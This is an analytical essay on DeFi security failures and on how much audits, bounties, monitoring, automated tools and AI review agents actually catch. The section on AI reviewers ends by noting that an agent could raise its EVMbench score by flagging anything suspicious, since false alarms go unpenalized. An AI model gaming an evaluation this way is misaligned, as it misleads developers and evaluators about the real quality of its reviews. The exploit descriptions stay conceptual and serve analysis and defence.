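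No price feed could have reported the correct value of the rsETH collateral, because it depended on how Kelp would divide the loss, which Kelp had not yet decided. The service providers calculated that 112,204 rsETH on other chains no longer had backing. If Kelp spread the loss over all holders, each token would lose 112,204 / (629,689 + 112,204), or about 15%, of its value. If only holders on the other chains bore the loss, their tokens would lose about 74%, and those on Ethereum would lose nothing. Aave would be left with $123.7 million of unpaid debt in the first case and $230.1 million in the second.

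Aave's service providers stressed that its contracts "continued to function as designed". This was accurate, but lenders could not withdraw their ether. The collateral covered the loans only at the reported price, and that price was too high for rsETH on the other chains no matter how Kelp divided the loss.

### Whether auditors should have caught it

OpenZeppelin responded to the Kelp theft by saying that audits do not typically examine how a team configures outside services or what happens if one fails. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) makes the same point about Kelp's trust in its verifier. A verifier setting may not appear in the source code that auditors read, and a team can change it the day after the audit ends.

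Rekt criticizes the auditors of Kelp and Drift because "neither had asked who was allowed to sign for it." Users who hear that a protocol has passed five audits seldom learn what those audits did not cover. OpenZeppelin concedes that the industry has often treated "audited" as meaning "secure".

Limited scope is a sound defense against the charge of careless auditing, since an auditor who agreed to read Kelp's contracts did not promise to inspect LayerZero's servers. It is a much weaker defense for anyone who used the audits to reassure depositors, because an audit's narrow scope is what makes "audited, therefore safe" misleading. Protocols and the advisers who count their audits are mainly responsible for that claim, but auditors share some responsibility when they let a client use their name this way.

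OpenZeppelin's heading "Why No Audit Would Have Caught This" overstates the case. The number of verifiers was a public setting, and Aave's technical adviser had found it during a fairly brief review. Runtime Verification likewise writes that no pre-launch review had identified the assumption as a risk. That may be strictly true, but the adviser's suggestion was public for more than a year before the theft.

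The adviser and Neodyme both found the relevant fact but didn't work out its consequences. As a remedy, Runtime Verification proposes that a team list every party the system trusts, then ask what an attacker could do after corrupting each one. For Kelp's verifier, the answer would have been that one false signature could empty the adapter. Runtime Verification sells formal modeling for this purpose, which could help with complicated systems, but a team could have worked out this answer by hand.

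OpenZeppelin recommends continuous review, a service it sells. The case for it depends partly on facts that LayerZero disputes. OpenZeppelin says that Kelp set the number of verifiers once and never revisited it. If so, a single review at launch would have been enough to find the problem. LayerZero says that Kelp started with two verifiers and later removed one. If that is right, a launch review would have approved the original setting and missed the change, so continuous review would have been more useful.

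### Controls that limit the harm

No list of assumptions will be complete, and some assumptions will be impossible to verify. A protocol can also limit how much a thief gains when an assumption fails.

Kelp already used such limits elsewhere. Its deposit contract on Base capped new rsETH at 500 a day, and upgrades to several of its contracts had to wait three or ten days. The adapter released 116,500 rsETH in response to one message. At 500 a day, releasing that much would have taken 233 days. A limit that low would be impractical for a busy bridge because honest users also make large transfers, but even a much higher one would have given Kelp time to react.

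A limit protects funds only if a thief can't raise it. At Drift, the thieves used their new administrative powers to lift the withdrawal caps in five markets. A compulsory delay on such changes would have prevented this, or at least given people time to notice. Quiver Crypto's *Drift Protocol Exploit* reports that on 26 March, six days before the theft, Drift had moved to a multisig with no delay. Four Pillars doesn't confirm that date, but also blames the multisig's low threshold and the lack of further safeguards.

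Legitimate changes can weaken a limit too. ACI's 2025 proposal set a cap of 900 rsETH on deposits at Aave on Arbitrum. The risk adviser Chaos Labs had based that figure on how much rsETH traders could sell without moving the price too far. In April 2026 the thieves deposited more than 36,000 rsETH there, so the cap must have risen at least fortyfold. The original cap would have protected nearly all of the ether they borrowed there.

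Emergency powers saved a substantial amount. Kelp froze the thieves' receiving address before a second forged message, for 40,000 rsETH, could take effect. Three days after the theft, by Rekt's account, Arbitrum's Security Council seized about 30,766 ether, worth roughly $71 million. Nine of its twelve members voted for this. Critics objected that a small group should not be able to move anybody's money by decree, much as Ethereum Classic's supporters had objected to the fork after The DAO. Thieves can also misuse a security council's powers, as they had just done at Drift. Arbitrum's threshold of nine signers makes that much harder than Drift's threshold of two.

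Separating markets also helped the lender Morpho, which had about $1 million of exposure to rsETH in two isolated markets. The trouble did not spread to its other markets. Aave's insurance fund was less dependable. Within two days, contributors of about 80% of its ether had given notice to withdraw, and the service providers recommended pausing the fund to keep them in.

LayerZero has built a multisig called OneSig that lets signers download transactions and use their own machines to compute the fingerprint they sign, which prevents the company's servers from slipping in an extra transaction. Signers could still misunderstand a transaction they can see in full, so they need a plain description of its effects. They also need to be careful with their signing devices. LayerZero disclosed that one of its signers had once used the company's signing device for a personal trade, apparently by mistake.

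After the theft, LayerZero stopped signing for applications that have no other required verifier. LayerZero's *Ongoing Security Updates* (2026) announced that default settings would require at least three verifiers from 9 July. The benefit depends on how independent the verifiers are. Suppose thieves have a 1% chance of corrupting any given verifier in a year. If two verifiers are independent, the chance of corrupting both is 0.01%. If both read from the same data servers, thieves can defeat both by corrupting the servers, so the second verifier adds almost no protection.

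Verifiers can share software as well as data. According to the same announcement, all verifiers that use LayerZero's service for submitting signatures run variants of one program, so a bug in it could affect several at once. LayerZero is writing a second program in another language, and its own verifier will require the two to agree. That verifier now also checks several independent data sources from different providers and locations.

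Kelp has alleged that LayerZero's verifier and one run by Nethermind shared many administrators, a claim CoinDesk did not verify. Under LayerZero's standard design, administrators can delay messages but not forge them. If Kelp is right, the overlap would therefore be a greater risk to the bridge's operation than to its funds.

The lending project Sky chose more varied verifiers for messages that carry its governance decisions between chains. ChainSecurity's *Sky LayerZero Governance DVN* describes three groups: Chainlink's messaging service, a multisig that Sky controls, and a set of LayerZero verifiers. A message needs approval from any two of the three. Because the groups rely on different technology and people, one deceived developer is much less likely to compromise two of them. The bridge also keeps working if one group goes offline, whereas requiring every verifier to sign would let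 any one of them stop it.

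## Following up warnings, fixes and old code after launch

Even when reviewers check the right property, code and assumptions, their conclusion can go out of date without anyone editing the program. One reason is that people learn more about the program's weaknesses. In 2021 Trail of Bits rated the arithmetic in Balancer's linear pools "Moderate". It has since tightened its criteria and now rates any code without a comprehensive rounding strategy "Weak".

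The conditions a program runs in also change. A busy market can empty, or a token that was hard to manipulate can become easy to manipulate as trading declines. The people who would have responded to an alarm may have moved on to another product.

Long survival is weak evidence that old code is safe. On 10 June 2026 an attacker took about $1.34 million from four old pools on the Solana exchange Raydium. BlockSec's *~$5.98M Lost* (2026) reports that the program had not changed for 1,254 days. It had been vulnerable all that time because it never checked that the share tokens used to calculate a payout were the pool's own.

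A guarantee therefore has to be maintained. Whoever finds a fault has to report it, and the team has to judge its severity, write a fix and deploy it. Other teams that copied the code also need to hear about the fault. Each of these steps has failed in practice.

### Warnings and severity ratings

Nostra, a lending protocol on the Starknet network, got its prices from the oracle Pragma. On 17 September 2026, Nostra announced that someone had manipulated the price of its NSTR token and borrowed about $3.5 million against it. According to Rekt's *Nostra* (2026), Pragma says it had already warned Nostra that the NSTR price feed was high-risk.

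The danger was visible without specialist knowledge. All the NSTR in circulation was worth about $550,000 that morning, according to outside trackers, so no realistic price could have justified a loan more than six times that size. One researcher calculated that the false price was about 8,306 times the real one and that the collateral was worth roughly $421. A low cap on total borrowing against NSTR would have limited the loss even with a false price.

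Nostra had also had trouble with prices in March 2025, when it paused borrowing against two other tokens because its oracle had overstated their value about threefold. It admitted that it had no fallback price source.

Nostra has published only part of its account. It disclosed the theft before security firms posted about it, confirmed the amount, and said it had paused its market and would publish a post-mortem. Rekt reported that none had appeared by 23 September. Pragma is therefore the only source for the claim about the warning, and it has a reason to direct attention elsewhere, because its oracle averaged the false quote with a sound one instead of rejecting it. If Pragma did give the warning, depositors needed it as much as Nostra did, since they could have withdrawn their money.

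A warning is also easier to act on if it includes an estimate of how much harm the fault could do. Trail of Bits gave its Balancer finding an "undetermined severity" rating, without such an estimate.

### Wormhole's unfinished repair

Wormhole is a bridge between Ethereum and Solana. It was supposed to create wrapped ether on Solana only after checking signatures that confirmed a matching deposit, but an outdated function let a thief bypass this check. The thief created 120,000 wrapped ether and took about $326 million, according to Halborn. The theft happened on 2 February 2022, the date of Wormhole's announcement as quoted in Fortune (2022).

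Wormhole's developers had replaced the faulty function in their code before the theft. Omnia's *Lessons from the Wormhole Exploit* dates the change to almost three weeks earlier, which puts it in mid-January. The Verge's *Wormhole cryptocurrency platform hacked for $325 million after error on GitHub* also reports that the project's public repository contained a fix that the live bridge lacked. A repository can date a change to when a developer wrote it, which may be before outsiders could read it, so the thief may have had much less than three weeks to study the fix.

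Omnia suggests that the developers were only clearing up warnings about outdated functions and did not realize they were closing a security hole. If so, the process had failed before deployment, because nobody had rated the fault, so nobody saw a reason to hurry. Omnia also thinks the thief probably spotted the change. This is an inference, but a plausible one, since anyone comparing the old and new versions could see which function the developers had replaced.

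Some protocols have to publish a fix before using it. OpenZeppelin explains that at Compound, a large lending protocol whose community votes on changes, proposed security fixes are public for seven days before they take effect. During that week, anybody can work out what flaw the fix addresses.

The alternative is to keep the details secret. In March 2026 Aztec Labs, which develops a privacy network, found a critical fault in its live system. It planned to release a fix in July and reveal nothing specific until then. This avoids giving thieves a hint, as Wormhole's repository may have done. But users who leave money in the faulty system would go months without being able to judge the risk.

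### A known fault in copied code

The second version of Compound is the most copied lending protocol, according to BlockSec's *Hundred Finance Incident* (2024). The copies inherited a rounding fault that was disastrous in empty markets, though harmless in busy ones.

Depositors in a Compound market hold shares, each worth the market's assets divided by the number of shares. When a user withdraws a given sum, the contract calculates how many shares to cancel and rounds down. If a market holds $200 and has issued only two of the smallest units of its share token, each unit is worth $100. A user who withdraws $199 should give up 1.99 units, but the contract cancels only one. If the market had issued two million units, the same rounding would cost it at most a hundredth of a cent.

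The property that users can withdraw only what their shares are worth therefore held only if no market accepted as collateral was nearly empty. The code did not enforce this condition, so teams that copied Compound had to maintain it themselves.

Hundred Finance, one of the copies, did not. Rekt's *Hundred Finance* recounts that it had set up two markets for the same form of bitcoin, but its website used only one. The other was live but empty, and in April 2023 a thief used it to take about $7.4 million. OpenZeppelin had audited Compound's original code, and a group called WhiteHatDAO had audited Hundred in February 2022, but neither audit prevented the theft.

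Other teams had reason to know about the danger after that. In 2023, ForkLog reports, Compound experts described the fault and the conditions that made it exploitable. Sonne Finance, another copy, already had a way to avoid it, which was to raise the amount users could borrow against a newly added token only gradually.

Sonne's precaution failed in May 2024, when its users voted to add a token called VELO. The team scheduled the steps as separate transactions with a two-day delay, after which anyone could execute them. This let a thief choose the timing and exploit the new market while it was still empty. CertiK's *Sonne Finance Incident Analysis* puts the loss at about $20 million. The same fault had emptied Hundred thirteen months earlier.

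Sonne knew about the fault but left it in the code and relied on people to carry out the steps in a safe order. Rekt's *Sonne Finance* concludes that such steps should be atomic, so that nobody can execute some of them without the rest. Changing the contract to block the use of an empty market as collateral would have been a more dependable fix.

Either precaution would have been cheap compared with the loss. During the theft, a researcher from the security firm Fuzzland added about $100 worth of VELO to the market so that it was no longer empty. This protected the remaining $6.5 million, according to Unchained.

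Unchained also cites a count of 128 copies of Compound's second version. No one is clearly responsible for notifying all the developers of these copies, and some developers may have stopped maintaining theirs. A depositor can still ask a protocol's team which faults have been found in the original since the team copied it, and what the team did about each one.

### Old code that still holds money

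Aztec Connect, an earlier product of Aztec Labs, let people use Ethereum services privately. It was a rollup, a system that processes batches of transactions outside the main blockchain and sends Ethereum a proof that each batch is valid. The company stopped taking deposits in March 2023 and urged users to withdraw, then permanently gave up its administrative powers in April 2024. Rekt's *Aztec Connect* reports that two attacks in June 2026 took about $2.28 million that users had left behind.

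The rollup was supposed to credit a deposit only if somebody had paid it in. The proof covered all the transactions in a batch, but the Ethereum contract collected deposits only for the number of transactions that the batch declared. Nothing checked the declared number against the proof, so the rollup could credit a deposit that the contract had never collected. The cryptography worked correctly, but each half of the system relied on the other to prevent this.

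BlockSec found that the fault existed before the shutdown, but that anyone could exploit it after an upgrade on 10 April 2024 let all users submit batches. Users needed this access to withdraw without Aztec Labs' help, because the company was about to stop processing batches. The Defiant's *Aztec Connect Drained of $2.1M Through Deprecated Contract Three Years After Shutdown* says that nobody outside the company audited the upgrade. It attributes this claim to BlockSec, but BlockSec's own analysis doesn't mention it. Rekt says only that this was "reportedly" the case.

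DeFi developers often offer immutability as a guarantee, and at Aztec Connect that guarantee held. Nobody could change the contract's rules or take back control of it. But immutability doesn't ensure that the code is correct, and it preserves any fault that nobody finds in time.

On 12 September 2023, when Aztec Labs still controlled the same system, a researcher reported an earlier flaw that put about $5 million at risk. The company restricted access to the affected function and fixed the flaw by 27 September, according to Immunefi's *Aztec Multiple-Spend Error Bugfix Review*. An honest researcher who found the later flaw in 2026 could not have reported it to anyone able to fix it, and a public warning would also have alerted thieves.

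Keeping the administrative keys would have created other problems. Somebody would have had to guard them for as long as any money remained, and thieves could have stolen them, much as attackers took over Drift's administrative powers. Users would also have had to keep trusting a company that had moved on to another product. A long pause would have trapped users who still wanted to leave. A full outside review just before the company gave up control looks like the best compromise, because that was its last chance to act on the findings.

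Three days after the first attack, thieves drained about $2.165 million from another retired Aztec product, a payments system that had closed in 2022. The Block's *Aztec investigates $2 million exploit of deprecated payments product* (2026) reports that Aztec Labs had no control over that contract either. According to Rekt's *Aztec Bridge*, the developers had removed the component that enabled the flaw from their code years earlier. The old contract still used that component, but a reader of the current repository would not have found it.

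Some old contracts are harder to inspect because their developers never published the source. Truebit, a computing protocol, lost about $26 million in 2026 through one such contract. Raydium had not published the source of its old program either, so BlockSec had to reconstruct the code from its compiled form. Withholding the source probably discourages volunteer reviewers more than thieves, who can expect a larger payoff for the same work. AI tools are making it easier to search old code for faults, as Blockaid's *$2.19M Drained on Aztec* points out.

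Old permissions can be as dangerous as old balances. Marketplace users often authorize a contract to move their tokens, and that permission can remain valid after the marketplace closes. Magic Eden stopped using one payment contract in late 2024 and later closed the marketplace that had used it. White reports in *Magic Eden users lose NFTs and $1.8 million in wETH* that thieves then exploited the old permissions to take digital collectibles and about $1.78 million in wrapped ether.

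A similar problem appeared at Troves, an investment service on Starknet, which paused the affected vault and two others after a theft. EconoTimes' *Troves Estimates Preliminary Loss of About 8.6 Bitcoin (BTC) in Vault Exploit* (2026) reported on 1 November that the theft involved "lingering contract access". A shutdown plan should therefore cover permissions as well as deposits.

### Bounties that prevented thefts

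Bug bounties have prevented some large losses. In 2022 Aurora, a network that runs Ethereum programs on the NEAR blockchain, paid $6 million to a researcher known as pwning.eth for reporting a flaw that could have exposed up to $200 million. Varzim reported for the news site Blockworks that nobody had stolen anything before the repair. Aurora's developers acknowledged that they should have found the flaw much earlier.

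Aurora's *Bug Bounty Program / Reports and Rewards* records another payment that September, of $800,000, for a fault in the check on deposits. An attacker could have reused one proof of a deposit to create unlimited tokens.

The person who found the flaw that Aztec Labs fixed in 2023 received $450,000. The system did not properly restrict the remainder from a division, which let somebody claim the same money several times. Aztec Labs said that only a malicious sequencer, the party that assembles batches, could have exploited the flaw. The company still treated it as urgent, which was sensible because it later decided to let anyone submit batches.

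Aurora's $6 million bounty payment was only about 3% of the money at risk, and Aztec's $450,000 payment was about 9%. These payments show that a bounty can work, but Euler's offer of $1 million produced no report of the fault later used to drain Euler. A bounty program also needs someone to pay the reward and someone to fix the fault. Rekt says that Aztec Connect had no bounty by 2026.

### Monitoring, pausing and rescue

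An alarm is useful only if somebody can act on it quickly. In the table, the Aztec figures come from Blockaid and the Sonne figures from Halborn. Money On Chain's *Panic Button Activation Incident Report* describes a flaw in the oracle system of a bitcoin-backed protocol. For the bitcoin bridge Nomic, the delay comes from Harrison (2026), *Osmosis took 74 days to discover 40-BTC Nomic exploit*, and the amounts come from Rekt.

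| Case | When somebody noticed | Who could act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money On Chain, April 2026 | Before any theft | The protocol could pause | No loss |
| Aztec Connect, June 2026 | Six minutes before the main theft | Nobody | $2.19 million lost, and about $88,000 more the next day |
| Sonne, May 2024 | The team noticed after about 25 minutes | The team could pause, and outsiders could add tokens | $20 million lost, $6.5 million saved |
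| Nomic, June 2026 | After 74 days | The exchange Osmosis could freeze some tokens | About 18 bitcoin lost, 22.65 frozen |

Rekt reports that Aztec Labs identified the theft from the Aztec Connect contract within four minutes, so it is wrong to call the contract "unmonitored", as Rekt does. But nobody had the power to stop the contract. Blockaid, which sells monitoring, argues that six minutes would be enough to save a live protocol. That is realistic if the pause is automatic or one person can trigger it, but much less so if several key holders have to read and sign a transaction.

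Nomic, by contrast, appears to have had no active maintainers. Osmosis found the missing money only when it investigated its holdings after the Nomic protocol had halted. By then, 36% of Osmosis's own bitcoin token had no backing. Regularly comparing the tokens issued with the bitcoin held would have revealed the shortfall much sooner.

Pausing a protocol has drawbacks even when it works. During Money On Chain's pause, users could still transfer and trade two of its tokens but could not create or redeem them through the protocol. Anyone who needed to redeem them had to sell at whatever price buyers offered instead.

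Compound limits this power by giving it to six trusted signers who can suspend some functions but can't stop people from withdrawing their own money. This protects users from the signers, but a guardian with the same restrictions might have been unable to stop the thefts at Raydium and Aztec Connect, where the money left through withdrawal functions. Protocols have to choose between these risks, and depositors should be able to find out which one a protocol has accepted.

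The operators of an entire network can do more. Astera, a lending protocol, reported that after a theft in October 2025 its team recovered $440,000 with help from the Linea network and an exchange, and Linea's security staff froze another $380,000. Together, this was almost the entire loss. Auditors had already reviewed all the mechanisms involved, so network control protected users where the audits had not. That control raises the same objection as the seizure on Arbitrum after the Kelp theft.

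The Cronos blockchain went much further in September 2026. After an attacker borrowed $120.4 million from the lender Tectonic against a token with an inflated price, Cronos rolled back 10,961 blocks, the groups of transactions that make up the chain, and recovered $111.2 million, about 92% of the total. The fork after The DAO had reversed a specific theft, but a rollback also cancels unrelated transactions in the same blocks, so a seller who had already delivered goods could lose the payment. The rollback also showed users that a completed transaction on Cronos is final only as long as its operators agree.

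Outside rescuers can act without any special power over a protocol, but users have to trust them too. During the Magic Eden thefts, a group led by the researcher 0xQuit used the same weakness to take 23,155 collectibles worth more than $5.7 million before thieves could. The owners had not agreed to this and had to rely on 0xQuit's promise to return the collectibles once the owners had canceled the old permissions.

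Bounty arrangements can break down. In September 2026, someone exploited a flaw in Liquid Network, a blockchain linked to Bitcoin, to create about 4,000 unbacked bitcoin tokens and drain $320 million. The person returned 3,400 bitcoin and kept about 598.5. Rekt reports that people still dispute whether this was a bounty or a theft. Publishing clear terms in advance, including a maximum reward and a deadline for returning the rest, would make such cases easier to judge.

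## Measuring what audits, tools and proofs catch

To estimate how much protection an audit, a tool or a proof usually gives, several studies have counted faults and thefts across many protocols.

### What auditors report and what causes losses

Beyer made the largest comparison, collecting 23,818 findings that 22 audit firms published between January 2022 and March 2026. Beyer compared these with 218 incidents from the same period in the Rekt News archive, which caused about $7.76 billion in losses. Software sorted the findings into about twenty categories, first by matching words in their titles and then, for harder cases, with a language model.

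About 60% of the audit findings were low-severity or informational, and 17% were critical or high. Logic errors, poor code quality and missing input checks made up 37.6% of findings but only 3.8% of losses. Stolen keys, deception, compromised outside software and manipulated governance votes caused 49.6% of losses and hardly appear in audit reports.

Beyer attributes the mismatch to the limits of what an audit covers, which is surely right for keys and deception. But losses from logic errors may be small because auditors found these errors and developers fixed them before anyone could exploit them, or because most such findings were harmless to begin with. Beyer did not trace findings to their fixes, so the totals are consistent with either explanation. The mismatch therefore does not show that auditors are looking for the wrong faults.

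The 49.6% figure also depends heavily on the Bybit theft, which accounts for 18.4% of all losses. Without it, the share falls to about 38%. These causes explain 69 of the 218 incidents, or 32%. The dataset also includes 24 incidents at centralized exchanges, conventional companies that hold their customers' money. The exchanges lost $2.28 billion, mostly in ways that no smart contract audit could have prevented, so these causes probably account for a smaller share of losses at DeFi protocols alone.

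Beyer writes that critical and high-severity findings stayed between 15% and 17% of the total in every complete year, but the paper's own figure for 2022 is 22.7%. The share then fell each year, to 15.0% in 2025. This decline may have little to do with code quality, because the number of firms publishing reports rose from twelve in 2022 to seventeen in 2024, and firms grade severity differently.

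Beyer's classification of the Ronin bridge theft is a bigger problem. Beyer attributes the $624 million theft in 2022 to stolen keys, yet gives only $502 million as that year's total for all four human causes, so Ronin must be in another category. Counting it as a human-caused loss would raise the human share of losses over the whole period from 49.6% to about 58%, so the error understates Beyer's main finding.

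Beyer also reports that 105 of the 218 incidents (48%) hit protocols with at least one earlier public audit, and that most of these incidents had causes outside the audit's scope. Beyer supports the second claim with a list of the twelve largest cases, classing nine as outside the usual scope. Judging by the causes listed, only eight were, because the theft from FEI and Rari exploited reentrancy, an ordinary fault in code. The list also omits Cetus and Balancer, which had each been audited several times and each lost more than at least five of the protocols listed. Beyer took the audit labels from Rekt News, and these omissions suggest that 105 is an undercount.

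Gattermayer and colleagues provide better evidence on scope because they compared each incident with the audit reports they could find. Of the 68 incidents with a known earlier audit, 46 fell outside the scope of every audit, 20 fell inside at least one, and 2 were unclear. Incidents outside scope accounted for 94.4% of the losses, or 72.1% without KelpDAO and Drift. Without those two, the average loss was roughly $2.4 million outside scope and $1.8 million inside. Faults in code that auditors had read were therefore fairly common, and typically didn't cause much smaller losses.

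"Outside scope" also covers several kinds of failure, including stolen keys, altered websites and attacks on contracts deployed after the audit. A team can address the last kind by having the new contract audited, but no review of contract code will protect a key. The 94.4% is therefore not an estimate of the losses that code review could never prevent. The firm that produced the dataset, ack3, sells the wider reviews that this result favors, so an independent check would be useful.

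For the 20 incidents within an audit's scope, the most relevant audit was between 3 and 56 months old, with a median of 18 months. Three audits were less than six months old, nine were between 6 and 23 months, and eight were at least two years old. The dataset can't show whether audits become less reliable with age because it includes no surviving protocols, whose audits may be just as old.

A third study, *SoK: Root Causes of $1 Billion Loss in Smart Contract Real-World Attacks* (Rezaei, Eshghie and colleagues, 2025), examined 50 large attacks from 2022 to 2025 that each involved at least one contract vulnerability. It excluded incidents caused only by stolen keys or human error, which code review could not have affected. It traced 28% of the attacks to familiar coding faults, and 24% each to flawed economic design, failures in governance or upgrades, and outside dependencies.

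This split depends on judgment. Rezaei and colleagues write that Euler's code "executed exactly as intended" and that the intention was at fault, while Stephens traced the same theft to a missing check. But familiar coding faults would probably remain a minority even if several cases were reclassified, so a reviewer who searches only for known fault patterns will miss many of the expensive problems that involve code.

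### Whether audited protocols are safer

Like the 2026 dataset, Beyer's data do not include the share of all protocols that had audits, so the 48% figure cannot show whether audits reduce risk. The table shows two invented cases, each with 1,000 protocols, of which 100 were robbed once. In both cases, 48 of the 100 victims had an audit.

| | If 80% of protocols have audits | If 40% of protocols have audits |
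|---|---|---|
| Audited protocols robbed | 48 of 800 (6%) | 48 of 400 (12%) |
| Unaudited protocols robbed | 52 of 200 (26%) | 52 of 600 (8.7%) |
| Risk for audited protocols, relative to unaudited | 0.23 | 1.4 |

In the first case, audited protocols face about a quarter of the risk that unaudited ones do. In the second, they face about 1.4 times the risk. In general, if s is the share of victims with an audit and p is the share of all protocols with one, the relative risk is

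[s / (1 − s)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)].

Audited and unaudited protocols face equal risk when s equals p. With s at 48%, audited protocols are safer on average if more than 48% of all protocols have audits.

The same problem affects trends. In Beyer's data, the share of incidents that hit audited protocols fell from 70% in 2023 to 29% in 2025. This could mean that audits became more effective, that fewer new projects paid for them, or that Rekt News recorded them less thoroughly.

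Zhou and colleagues did count the protocols that nobody had attacked. Their survey covers 181 incidents on Ethereum and BSC up to April 2022. They matched 776 protocols from the tracking site DeFiLlama with the incidents and with public lists of audits. Attackers had hit 23 of the 563 audited protocols (4.1%) and 33 of the 213 unaudited ones (15.5%). This gives a relative risk of 0.26, close to the first invented case.

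Zhou and colleagues conclude that an audit can cut the probability of an exploit by a factor of four, but call this a rough approximation because they could match only 56 attacked protocols. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since a standard calculation of sampling error puts the relative risk between about 0.16 and 0.44. It is less certain that the audits caused the difference. Teams that pay for audits may also write better tests and hire more experienced developers. But audited protocols probably also hold more money and so attract more attackers, which would make audits look less effective than they are.

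The timing of the data may also exaggerate the benefit of audits. The audit lists date from June 2022, after the last of the incidents. Protocols that closed after a theft could not be audited later, so some initially unaudited protocols may be in the audited group only because they avoided an attack long enough to get an audit.

Zhou and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to past incidents and found no strong evidence that "preventive defense", which combined audits with the ability to pause a protocol, reduced harm (p = 0.21). This does not necessarily contradict the factor of four, because every protocol in the model had already suffered an incident. The model could test whether audited victims lost less, but not whether audits had prevented thefts. A p-value of 0.21 in a small sample is also weak evidence of no effect.

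Zhou and colleagues read 30 audit reports from that period, written by six firms, and found that 29 addressed faults in contract code, 19 addressed protocol design, and 14 addressed outside services and operations. The average report dealt with 35% of the known types of code fault, 14% of design fault types and 5% of outside fault types. Auditors may have checked more than they wrote down, so their actual coverage may have been higher, but a depositor can rely only on what they wrote. Design flaws received less coverage than code faults but contributed to nearly as many incidents (40%, compared with 42%).

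No similar count exists for the years since 2022. As a crude estimate, the relative risk for audited protocols would be about 0.35 if 73% of protocols still had audits, as Zhou and colleagues found, and 48% of victims had them, as in Beyer's data. This estimate mixes different periods and types of company, so it deserves little weight. The available evidence suggests that audited protocols are safer, but it does not show how much of the difference comes from the audits.

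### What automated tools find

Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools*, tested whether software could have prevented real thefts. They took 127 attacks from Zhou and colleagues' data, with total losses of $2.3 billion, and ran five open-source tools on the contracts involved. All five tools ran without a description of what the contract was supposed to do.

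The tools had detectors for the type of fault behind 32 of the attacks, and they found the fault in 11 of these. All 11 were reentrancy faults, and together they cost $149.8 million, about 6% of the losses. Slither, a static analysis tool, found all 11. Mythril, which explores possible paths through a program, found one, and the other three tools found none. No tool had a detector for the two most common causes of the attacks, missing logic or safety checks and manipulated price oracles.

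The tools also produced many warnings about issues that attackers had not exploited. Chaliasos and colleagues checked five warnings of one type from the tool Solhint, and all were false alarms. They did not check most of the others, but argue that these were probably false or harmless because the contracts held millions of dollars and attackers would have exploited any real fault. This argument is reasonable on the whole, but the fault at Raydium existed for more than three years before anyone exploited it.

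The low score of 11 out of 127 understates the tools' value because every contract in the test had already passed whatever checks its developers ran before launch. If a developer had used Slither, seen a warning and fixed the fault, that contract would probably never have entered the data. For example, four of the five tools look for integer overflow, which caused none of the 127 attacks. The tools may be part of the reason, along with newer versions of Solidity, which stop a program when a number overflows. The test therefore measures how much the tools would have added to the checks developers were already making.

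Chaliasos and colleagues also considered tools that need a person to write down the intended property, such as fuzzers and formal verification software. They judged, without running the tools, that these could have prevented 47 attacks involving faulty logic or missing checks. The estimate assumes that somebody would have chosen the right property, which is the step that failed at Balancer.

Chaliasos and colleagues overestimate how many attacks the two kinds of tool together could have prevented. They put the total at 75, or 59%, but the 11 detected attacks and 47 estimated ones add up to at most 58, or 46%. Their total must include at least 17 attacks that the automatic tools had detectors for but missed when the researchers ran them.

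They also surveyed 49 practitioners. About three-quarters of the auditors spent at most a fifth of their time on security tools. Just over half found the tools useful for auditing, and 38% did not. Auditors cared most about avoiding false alarms, because they have to examine each one, while developers cared more about missed faults.

A 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues, as summarized by Chaliasos and colleagues, examined what such tools could detect in principle. It compared 462 defects from audit contests and 54 exploits with the abilities of 38 tools, mostly without running them, and concluded that the tools could not detect about 80% of exploitable bugs. *Smart Contract Vulnerabilities, Tools, and Benchmarks* (2024), a literature review, explains the study's distinction between faults that a general rule can identify, such as reentrancy and overflows, and the many that can be found only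 by someone who understands what the contract is for.

This 80% was a limit of the tools that existed then, not of automated tools in general. Language models can read a protocol's documentation and work out what its code should do, which none of the five tools in the 2024 test could. The review also finds that researchers were still testing tools on old code. One widely used collection consists mainly of contracts written in Solidity 0.4, although most real applications by then used version 0.8. A tool's published accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to how it performs on current contracts.

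False alarms are hard to count because a real fault may cause no harm. Perez and Livshits found that attackers had seldom exploited the contracts that tools flagged. The others may still have been vulnerable, since attackers have no reason to exploit a contract that holds no money. Beyer notes that the money at risk was concentrated in a few of the flagged contracts.

*Do Automated Fixes Truly Mitigate Smart Contract Exploits?* (2025) describes a more direct test, in which researchers managed to exploit 91 of 143 contracts (64%) from a standard collection of vulnerable code. In 30 of the others, only the contract's owner could trigger the fault, or triggering it did no harm. Nine more had no public function through which an attacker could reach the fault. Although experts had labeled the collection by hand, it contained many faults that attackers could not use, so it is a poor standard for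 measuring missed faults or false alarms.

### AI systems as reviewers

In February 2026 OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the auditor OtterSec released EVMbench, a test of how well AI agents review contracts. An agent is a language model that can use software and carry out many steps by itself. EVMbench contains 120 serious faults from 40 projects that had been through public audit contests. The agent reads a project's code and writes a report, and another model marks which known faults the report identified. The best agent in the original test found 45.6% of the faults.

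*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) repeated the test with 26 combinations of models, settings and supporting software. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found the most faults, 57 of the 120 (47.5%). Changing the supporting software changed the same model's score by up to five percentage points. Most combinations ran only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

The models may have already seen the answers, because about 36 of the 40 contests had ended before August 2025 and their reports were public. Peng and colleagues therefore also collected 22 thefts that happened after the release of every model tested. Claude Opus 4.6 found the fault in 13 (65%) of the 20 cases they could grade. With so few cases, its true rate could easily be anywhere from about 40% to 85%, but the result still shows that the model was doing more than remembering published reports. It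 is also a large improvement on the older tools, though the two tests used different thefts.

All or nearly all of the eight agents found the fault in six of the 22 cases, typically a clear mistake within a single function. Only one agent found the fault in five others, and no agent found it in four. The hard cases usually involved several contracts or assumptions about an outside service, problems that human auditors also had trouble with at Euler and KelpDAO. In the older set, every agent missed a fault in rounding direction, the same general kind as Balancer's.

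In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 stated that part of a project's code was secure when it contained one of the serious faults. A developer who relied on that report would have been worse off than with no report on that part.

EVMbench and the new test both counted how many known faults an agent found, without measuring or penalizing false alarms, so an agent could raise its score by reporting anything suspicious. Peng and colleagues describe an agent that reports 20 faults, three of them real, and argue that checking them all would take more work than the agent saves. That seems too pessimistic if one of the three would have cost millions of dollars, but it is a fair warning about the scores.

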